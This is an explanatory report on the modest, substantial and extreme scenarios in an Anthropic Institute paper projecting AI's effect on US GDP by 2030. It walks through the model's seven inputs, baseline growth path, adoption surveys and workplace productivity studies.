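# The modest, substantial and extreme AI scenarios for the US economy to 2030

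## The paper, its baseline and what the three GDP figures mean

The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios are three projections of how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the US economy by the start of 2030. They come from the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran one model of the economy under three sets of assumptions about AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services the country produces in a year. It ends 1.6 percent above its level without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent above in the substantial scenario and 32.4 percent above in the extreme scenario. All three figures depend on their assumptions, and the economists attach no probabilities to them.

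### Who wrote the paper, and why

Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote the paper. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic. Jones published the 1995 growth model that the paper follows in its treatment of research. They say that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, that employment forecasts run from negligible to catastrophic, and that many of these numbers come from frameworks too different to compare. A reader comparing a small estimate with a large one cannot tell whether the economists disagree about how capable AI will be, how many firms will use it, or how an economy works. The paper uses a single model for every scenario, so any difference in the results must come from the inputs.

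The three scenarios roughly cover the range of published estimates. The modest one is slightly above an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate known for doubting that AI will bring large productivity gains. The substantial one matches 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies. The extreme one is well above those forecasts and is closest to studies of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

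The work appears in two documents. The working paper, number 2026-02 in the institute's series, has the equations, the inputs and their sources. The online scenario explorer, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, is for a wider public. A visitor answers five questions about AI and sees the economy the model computes from the answers. Anthropic released the explorer as version 1.0 and promised later versions. No revision of either document had surfaced by early December 2026, and on October 18 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* still gave the September dollar figures.

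Eighteen outside economists, among them Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer, read an early draft and sent comments. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Their comments changed the model, which now lets AI raise the return to capital and lets wages in the occupations AI affects diverge from wages elsewhere. Other objections remain unresolved. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. That last doubt is the most awkward for the project because users cannot express it with any set of answers in the explorer, since the model's equations allow employment in the exposed occupations to stay level or fall but not to grow.

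The publisher also has a commercial interest in AI. In August 2026, 43.8 percent of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 39.8 percent paid for OpenAI's, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic (2026) expects the institute's research to shape the company's own decisions. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' alone, and it discloses that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic because the equations are public, so the commercial interest matters more for the choice of inputs, several of which rest partly on Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude.

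Two months before the paper appeared, Korinek helped organize a public statement by economists. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the release that announced the statement on July 13, names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham as the other organizers and reports more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this now and build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

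Within days, the number of signatories was nearing 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and a dispute over the statement had begun. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that it calls on policymakers to steer a technology before they have any idea what they are doing, and said such steering had destroyed the nuclear power industry. Acemoglu, who had signed, replied that the present pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a program for displacing people from meaningful work, so redirecting it has to come first. The September paper takes up the statement's call for better economics. It gives Cochrane no reason to change his mind, because it assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios and so gives a government no basis for choosing which one to prepare for.

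### The path without AI

Each headline figure is the gap between GDP with AI and GDP without it. Korinek and colleagues had to construct the path without AI, since nobody can observe it. On that path, output per worker grows 1.67 percent a year, in line with productivity growth since the Second World War, and the labor force grows 0.33 percent a year. Official projections of labor force growth are nearer 0.4 percent, but 0.33 brings total growth to a round 2 percent.

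The path begins in 2024, which the paper treats as the last year before the use of large language models spread. If GDP in 2024 is set at 100, six years of 2 percent growth raise it to 100 × e^(6 × 0.02) = 112.7 at the start of 2030.

The e in that formula is the base of natural logarithms, or logs, which the paper uses for most of its calculations. A log change of 0.12 means multiplying by e^0.12, which is 1.127. Logs are convenient because successive changes can be added together. A small log change is close to the percentage change, so 0.02 in logs is a rise of 2.02 percent. The gap grows with larger changes, so 0.30 in logs is a rise of 35 percent and 0.80 is a rise of 123 percent.

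The 2 percent output growth on the no-AI path comes from labor, capital and measured total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of additional labor and capital. The model weights labor growth by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which starts at 60 percent. It weights capital growth by the capital share, the other 40 percent, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and the like. Labor grows 0.33 percent a year, which contributes 0.2 points, and capital grows 2 percent, which contributes 0.8 points. The remaining 1 point is measured TFP growth.

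The 60 percent labor share is a conventional figure, not a current measurement. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Both numbers may be right, because measures of the labor share vary with the sectors they cover and how they count the self-employed. It is safer to rely on how far the model's labor shares fall than on the levels they reach.

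The baseline matters most where AI's effect is small. If growth without AI were a quarter of a percentage point a year faster or slower than the paper assumes, GDP after six years would differ by about 1.5 percent, almost as much as the effect of AI in the modest scenario. An economist looking at actual GDP in 2030 could hardly tell that scenario from a slightly wrong baseline, but a gap of 32 percent would be too large for such an error to explain.

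### How to read the three figures

On the same index (2024 = 100), GDP at the start of 2030 is 114.5 in the modest scenario, 122.1 in the substantial and 149.3 in the extreme. Dividing each figure by 112.7 gives the headline gaps of 1.016, 1.083 and 1.324, with a small rounding difference in the last.

In 2025 prices, which remove the effect of inflation, GDP on the no-AI path rises from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $33.6 trillion in January 2030. It reaches $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, so AI adds roughly $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion to a year's output. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would take about ten months to produce the modest gain, four years to produce the substantial one and fourteen years to produce the extreme one.

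These figures all measure the size of the economy on a given date. The paper separately reports growth over the twelve months before the start of 2030, which is 2 percent without AI and 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent above the no-AI path but 40 percent above its own mid-2026 level, because the no-AI path also rises over that period. That 40 percent works out to about 10 percent a year over three and a half years. The 15.4 percent covers only the last year, when growth is fastest, and is a log change, equivalent to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent.

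In the paper, "2030" means the start of that year, three and a half years after the mid-2026 readings from which the scenarios begin. News reports and the paper itself often write "by 2030", which a reader could easily take to include the year. The difference is large in the extreme scenario. If each economy kept its final growth rate until the end of December 2030, the gaps would widen from 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent to about 2, 12 and 51 percent.

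### The model and its seven inputs

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, draws blood, charts vital signs, orders supplies and plans discharges. AI can take over some of these tasks, help with others and do nothing for the rest. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a task instance is one performance of it, so AI can handle some contract reviews while people do others unaided. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the explorer calls knowledge work) employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI can be used only for their tasks. AI affects all other occupations, from construction to food preparation, indirectly. When AI makes a task instance cheaper, the economy can produce more. When AI performs the instance without a worker, the income from it goes to the owners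 of capital, and some cognitive workers must look for jobs in the other group, which takes time and causes unemployment. A larger economy also spends more on research, which adds slightly to growth.

The division into two groups is crude. The explorer suggests nursing as a job displaced programmers might move to, but the paper's classification puts registered nurses among the cognitive occupations.

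Seven inputs differ between the scenarios. The values for the first three are those at the start of 2030; the other four stay constant.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Fraction of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Fraction of the instances of those tasks actually performed with AI |
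| Gain per instance (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Fall in the cost of an instance when AI is used on it, in logs |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright, without a worker |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | New tasks for people per task automated |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Effectiveness of a job search outside one's old occupation group, compared with one inside it |
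| Posting speed (θ) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Fraction of their worker shortage for which growing occupations advertise jobs each month |

The fraction of all task instances that AI performs is the affected share multiplied by the diffusion share. It is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. In mid-2026 it is 1.4 percent in all three, the product of an affected share of 0.14 and a diffusion share of 0.10. The gain per instance already differs then, at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, but almost all of the divergence in GDP comes after 2027.

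From left to right in the table, AI becomes more capable and more widely used, and workers have a harder time. The one exception is that employers in growing occupations advertise the jobs they need to fill five times as fast in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, which holds unemployment down. None of the scenarios combines very capable, widely used AI with plentiful new tasks for people, although that combination is possible in the model.

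### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks. The model includes no rapid advances in robotics that would extend AI to manual work, which is the main reason the paper stops at 2030. It also leaves out business cycles, financial market disruptions and policy responses such as taxing the gains, retraining workers or restricting AI. Brown mentions opposition to data centers and demands for a pause in AI development as political obstacles that the scenarios omit. The scenarios also omit catastrophic risks from AI. On the evening before Brown's article appeared, three Anthropic researchers warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

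The most serious gap in the GDP figures is in how the model treats demand. It calculates what the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. People who lose their jobs normally spend less, and the lost sales cost other people their jobs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot generate this spiral. The spiral would do the most damage in the extreme scenario, where the most people lose work, so that scenario's GDP is probably too high unless someone props up spending. The model also leaves out the demand from the boom in data-center construction, which would raise GDP in the short run.

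The paper may underestimate how much AI contributes through research. In its model, additional research makes workers in general more productive but does not improve AI. The model accounts for AI improving its own successors only through the assumed gain per instance, which rises fastest in the extreme scenario. Several reviewers thought this underestimates how much AI could speed up technical progress, and the authors call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

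## How much work AI can do and how much of it is done with AI

The three scenarios differ most in how much of the country's work AI performs by 2030. Korinek and colleagues calculate this from two shares. The affected share, m, is the fraction of tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay. The diffusion share, d, is the fraction of instances of those tasks that people perform with AI.

Contract review shows how AI can help with more work than people use it for. Once AI can help with reviewing contracts, all the pay that Americans earn for reviewing contracts counts toward m. Suppose they review 1,000 contracts in a day and use AI on 100 of them. Then d for this task is 0.10. They review the other 900 as before, perhaps because a client forbids AI or because the lawyer has never tried it. A better AI model might not change how those 900 are reviewed.

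### Only the product matters

The model's equations always multiply m by d, so only their product, AI's share of all task instances, affects the results. That share is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent at the start of 2030 in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios respectively. Every affected task is in the cognitive occupations, which account for 62.4 percent of all task instances, so AI's share of cognitive work is about 2 percent in mid-2026 and 6, 19 or 48 percent in 2030.

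Anthropic writes in the online explorer that, in the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, yet people still do most knowledge work without it. The same division explains how both can be true. Half is the affected share as a fraction of cognitive work (0.30 / 0.624 = 48 percent). AI performs only 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, which is about a fifth of knowledge work.

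Different combinations of AI capability and use can give the same product. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for only 8 percent of the instances of those tasks, the product would be 0.50 × 0.08 = 4 percent, as in the modest scenario. With the other inputs unchanged, GDP, wages and unemployment in 2030 would also match the modest scenario, even though this AI could handle 80 percent of knowledge work. So believing that AI is already extremely capable does not rule out the modest scenario. The two cases would probably diverge after 2030, since firms with very capable AI could expand its use without waiting for better models.

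### Where the 1.4 percent comes from

The starting value of m comes from observed exposure, a measure that Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built to track the risk that AI displaces workers. McCrory also co-wrote the scenarios paper. The measure starts from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough to pass a threshold. Fully automated use gets full weight, while assistive use, where a person works with Claude, gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then averaged across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

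Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Average coverage is 0.22 in the cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others. Weighting these by the two groups' shares of employment gives an overall average of 0.22 × 0.624 + 0.01 × 0.376 = 0.14.

That figure is probably too low for use as m in the model. It gives assistive use half weight because it was designed to measure displacement risk, whereas m should count automated and assisted work in full, since a separate input, the automation share, divides them later. If about half of the use is assistive, the average weight is 0.75, and counting all use fully would raise m to roughly 0.14 / 0.75 = 0.19, almost the modest scenario's value for 2030. The data also come from late 2025 and cover only Claude, so a task that people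 mostly do with a rival product may count as zero. Weighting by employment lowers the figure too, because m is meant to be weighted by pay, and the quarter of workers with the highest exposure earn 47 percent more than those with none.

Government job projections give the measure some independent support. Projected job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower in occupations where coverage is 10 percentage points higher. Ratings of what AI could do in theory show no such relationship on their own. The relationship is slight, though, and a measure that draws on Claude's users will partly reflect which occupations those users work in.

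The starting value of d has a weaker basis. It draws on the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US businesses about their operations every two weeks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the survey's AI supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32 percent when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Workers used AI in their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent weighted by employment.

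A firm counts as a user even if it only drafts some advertising copy with AI, so none of these percentages is a diffusion share. Such narrow use is common. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent had it in three or fewer business functions, and 65 percent limited workers' use to three or fewer kinds of task. Korinek and colleagues therefore set the diffusion share, d, by judgment at 0.10, well below the firm figures. If firms with 32 percent of employment use AI, they must use it on about 31 percent of the instances of affected tasks for d to reach 0.10. If they use it on only a tenth, d is 0.03 and AI performs less than half a percent of the economy's task instances.

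Results from other surveys vary, depending heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they count as use. Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys of AI use at work and found rates of about 5 to 40 percent for mid-2024, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Later estimates also differ widely. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work at about 41 percent in November 2025. A survey of senior executives by the Atlanta Fed and three foreign partners, summarized in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, found that 78 percent of US businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, more than four times the Census figure for the same months. The Census Bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks and counts all firms equally, whether they are four-person shops or banks, which explains part of the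 difference. The Ramp spending data, in which over 40 percent of businesses pay for Claude, come from Ramp's own customers.

Nobody counts task instances directly, so the true starting point could easily be half or double the paper's 1.4 percent. Such an error would hardly change the results for 2030, because Korinek and colleagues choose the 2030 values separately and draw each path to end there. The 2026 figures matter mainly for judging how far AI is from each scenario's 2030 values.

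### How the paper chose the values for 2030

The paper bases the affected share on ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. As Massenkoff and McCrory describe the ratings, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would also require software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. The 2030 values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are at the low end, in the middle and near the high end of the range these ratings give for the whole economy.

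The raters were judging the language models of early 2023 and had never seen an AI agent work alone for hours. Even so, they judged that AI could do 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent of office and administrative work. So the extreme scenario's value for 2030 is close to their upper estimate of what AI could already do seven years earlier.

This oddity arises because m changes its meaning. In 2026 it measures tasks that people visibly do with Claude, and in 2030 it measures tasks that AI could speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, the first definition gives 33 percent and the second 94 percent. For example, the raters considered authorizing drug refills fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe anyone using Claude for it. If m meant feasibility from the start, its 2026 value would be much higher, and d would have to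 be lower because the wider set of tasks would include many for which hardly anyone uses AI. Their product need not change. But part of the rise in m between 2026 and 2030 comes from the change in definition and would occur even if AI did not improve.

The paper has no equivalent ratings for the diffusion share. Korinek and colleagues describe its values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 as below the recent pace of language model adoption, and justify this caution with studies of earlier technologies. In a 1990 essay on the electric motor, Paul David traced a delay of about four decades between the first central power stations and the large productivity gains in factories, which had to be rebuilt around the new motors. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

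The oldest study the paper cites suggests that a technology can spread as fast as AI does in the extreme scenario. Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that American farmers' switch to hybrid corn followed S-shaped curves, and in Iowa hybrid seed went from about 10 percent of the corn acreage to 90 percent in roughly four years. In the extreme scenario, diffusion goes from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years. But a farmer could plant hybrid seed with the same equipment on the same field, whereas a hospital or insurer that adopts AI often has to change its software, its procedures and who answers for mistakes, so the electric motor is probably a better comparison for most firms.

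### Why the paths separate late

Between mid-2026 and 2030, both shares follow logistic curves, the S-shaped curves that Griliches used. Growth on such a curve is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near a ceiling. The ceiling for m is 0.624, all cognitive work. The ceiling for d is 1. In the paper's Equation 8′, the steepness of the curve for m is

κ = (1/3.5) × ln[ (0.624 − m₂₀₂₆)/m₂₀₂₆ × m₂₀₃₀/(0.624 − m₂₀₃₀) ]

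where 3.5 is the number of years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario this is (1/3.5) × ln(0.484/0.14 × 0.50/0.124) = 0.753. The meaning of κ is easiest to see in the ratio of the cognitive work AI has reached to the cognitive work it has not. That ratio starts at 0.14/0.484 = 0.289 and grows by a factor of e^0.753, or about 2.1, every year. By the start of 2028, a year and a half later, it is 0.289 × e^(0.753 × 1.5) = 0.895. Converting back to a share gives m = 0.624 × 0.895/1.895 = 0.295.

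The same calculation for d, with a ceiling of 1, gives 0.253. The product of m and d at the start of 2028 is then 7.5 percent. In the substantial scenario, m is 0.201 and d is 0.193, so the product is 3.9 percent. In the modest scenario, m is 0.164 and d is 0.136, so the product is 2.2 percent.

| Share of task instances that AI performs (m × d) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
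| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of task instances rises by 28.6 percentage points over the whole period, and 22.5 of those points come in the last two years. This is mainly because the share is the product of m and d, and both grow. Between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, m grows by a factor of 1.7 and d by a factor of 2.4, so their product quadruples.

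At the start of 2027, AI's share of task instances differs by no more than one percentage point across the three scenarios. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty about the 1.4 percent they all start from, so an economist could not tell from any current survey of AI use which path the country is on. The required growth rates are further apart, with the share having to grow over the three and a half years by an average of 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial and 140 percent in the extreme.

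### Whether better AI raises the affected share

By most tests, AI has improved very quickly in 2026. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR defines as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

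A longer time horizon means that AI can handle bigger pieces of software work, but the affected share, m, rises only when AI becomes useful for kinds of work it did not affect before. Programming already counts as largely covered, so an agent that moves from one-hour to three-day programming jobs adds almost nothing to m. That improvement is much more likely to raise the gain per instance or the automation share. Making AI useful for managing staff or negotiating with suppliers, for example, would raise m a good deal, but a time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to whether that is happening.

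METR's other results suggest that AI is progressing more slowly on work that a computer can't check. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is vague or takes months to show. Much cognitive work has no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two examples from the November report. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even within software, performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

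The commentator Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October. This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to measure real work, but it does not show that AI has stopped improving at real work. OpenAI's November post, the source of Naam's figure for that company, reports that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March.

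Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run the most direct test of the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

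But a task can count toward the affected share even if AI fails to meet an employee's standard on it. Under the Eloundou ratings, a task counts if AI lets a person do it in half the time. A draft that meets four fifths of the requirements may well save that much time, provided the person can quickly find what is missing. Epoch's results are therefore better evidence of how much work AI can do without a person, and of the size of the gain, than of m. They also come from a single research organization whose work is unusually similar to that of AI developers.

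A low value of 0.2 for what AI will be able to do by 2030 is therefore hard to defend. It amounts to a third of cognitive work, which is less than raters thought feasible in large parts of the office economy in 2023, and the corrected figure for current use is already about 0.19. The modest scenario does not need a value this low, since an affected share of 0.4 and a diffusion share of 0.10 would still give 4 percent. The case for small effects is more convincing if it rests on people using AI for few of the tasks it can help with, or saving little time when they do, than if it rests on AI remaining incapable.

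### How fast use is spreading

The newest data on use give that case some support. Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and no more than 23 percent expected to use it within six months, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 37 percent used it. The latest figures on a dashboard kept by the writer Dror Poleg, dated August 9, 2026, still ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to somewhat more than a third of the largest.

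Growth had looked much faster a year earlier. Allen calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the Census Bureau changed its question in between. It had previously asked about AI use in producing goods or services. Grundy and Breaux (2026) explain in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that the bureau used revised questions from November 17, 2025, and that a new supplement covered use across 15 business functions, from finance to customer service. The wider question raises the count of users, so it cannot explain why growth has been so slow since then.

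In the logistic curves, diffusion, d, grows by 23 percent between mid-2026 and mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 56 percent in the substantial scenario and 89 percent in the extreme scenario. If diffusion grew at the same rate as the share of firms using AI, its growth up to September 2025 would fall between the substantial and extreme scenarios, and its near standstill in early 2026 would be slower than the modest scenario.

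Diffusion can also rise inside firms that already use AI, and the larger scenarios depend on this. The starting value implies that the average firm using AI applies it to about 31 percent of the instances of affected tasks. If every firm in the country did the same, the diffusion share would be 0.31, which is more than the modest scenario assumes for 2030 but less than the substantial scenario's 0.4 and about half of the extreme scenario's 0.6. To reach those higher values, firms would have to use AI for a large part of their routine work. The Census Bureau's headline question cannot measure that change because firms answer it with yes or no.

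## How much more productive AI makes the tasks it is used on

The model's third input is the gain per instance, a, which is the fall in the cost of a task instance when AI performs it or helps a worker with it. This input is needed because the share of task instances performed with AI does not measure how much people gain from using it. A lawyer who reviews a contract with AI may finish in a fifth of the usual time or save no time, and the review counts toward AI's share either way.

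Korinek and colleagues put the log productivity gain from AI at the start of 2030 at 0.30 in the modest scenario, 0.45 in the substantial and 0.80 in the extreme. This means that when AI is used on a task, productivity is 35, 57 or 123 percent higher than without it. A task that takes an unaided worker 90 minutes would take 67, 57 or 40 minutes with AI, including time to check and correct its output.

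The gain follows a straight line over time, unlike m and d, which follow S-curves. It stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, it starts at 0.35 in mid-2026 and rises by 0.028 a year. In the extreme scenario, it starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.10 a year.

AI has to improve even for the line to stay flat at 0.30. The gain is an average over all the instances that AI performs, and people tend to use AI first where it helps most, so without improvement the average would fall as use spreads to less suitable work. The extreme scenario requires much more improvement, because AI performs 21 times as many instances in 2030 as in mid-2026 and the average gain still has to rise by more than three quarters.

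### What happens when people work with AI

The starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 are based on workplace studies. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents with and without it. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced agents gained the most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

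In logs, a 15 percent gain is 0.14, less than half of the modest scenario's 0.30. The modest scenario's figure is therefore not pessimistic, even though the comparison slightly understates what AI can do. The agents used a much older model than today's, and the average includes conversations in which they ignored its suggestions.

The higher starting values are based more on data from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive because of it, up from 28 percent and 20 percent a year earlier. A 50 percent increase is 0.41 in logs. If it describes a person's entire output, the gain on the part done with Claude must be larger, roughly 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.69. In line with these reports, the company's records show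 that its engineers merged 67 percent more code changes per person per day after they adopted the coding tool Claude Code.

Self-reports like these deserve suspicion, mainly because of a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent) (METR 2026). The developers overestimated how much AI helped them, which Anthropic acknowledges as a caveat to its own survey.

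The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, or 0.20 and 0.04 in logs. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

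More recent reports describe much larger gains. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. The one-year rise from 1.3 to 2 is 0.43 in logs, more than four times the annual rise in the extreme scenario, although some of it must come from people using AI for more of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

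Counts of finished code also suggest large gains, but the size of those gains depends on what the code is worth. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's total output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public repository for its coding tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produces more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours of unaided work, based on time estimates from three AI models.

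### Why time saved is not output gained

The largest estimate comes from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Alex Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. In the results, which Anthropic published in November 2025, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80 percent. Cutting the time to a fifth is a productivity gain of ln 5 = 1.6 in logs. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, and even in the extreme scenario they reach only half of it by 2030.

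One reason for the discount is that a transcript leaves out any checking, correcting and rewriting the person does after the conversation. At 80 percent savings, the 90-minute task takes 18 minutes. If the later work takes another 49 minutes, the gain drops from 1.6 to 0.30. That work is likely to take longest on tasks where the apparent saving is greatest. McCrory says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight of them more valuable.

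Some of the extra work falls on people other than the AI user. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes engineers who have to help co-workers with incomplete AI-written software, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to a growing number of poor submissions. A study that measures only the user's time leaves this work out.

The time estimates are also rough. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, not much worse than the 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates. But Claude tended to overestimate, and if it also overestimates how long a professional would take without AI, the estimated time saving will be too large.

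People's choice of tasks inflates the figure further. METR (2026) points out that a fivefold speedup on requests such as translating a paragraph into French may not apply to everything a translator does. O*NET counts all of this work as one task. If people bring Claude the parts it does fastest, the average speedup for the whole task is lower than the measured one, possibly much lower.

People also change what they do when some of it becomes cheap. Take an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents, at one hour each, and code changes, at five hours each. Splitting the day evenly gives four documents and 0.8 of a code change. AI then makes coding five times as fast, so the same split gives four documents and four code changes. There are three ways to express the improvement:

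- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 67 percent more productive.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is 200 percent more productive.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen by 124 percent.

The last figure is the one that matters for the economy, and METR shows that under simple assumptions it always lies between the other two. The 200 percent figure is too high because it counts each code change as five hours of work, when nobody would have spent that long on most of them. Anthropic's staff said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, so valuing that work by the time it would have taken without Claude exaggerates its worth.

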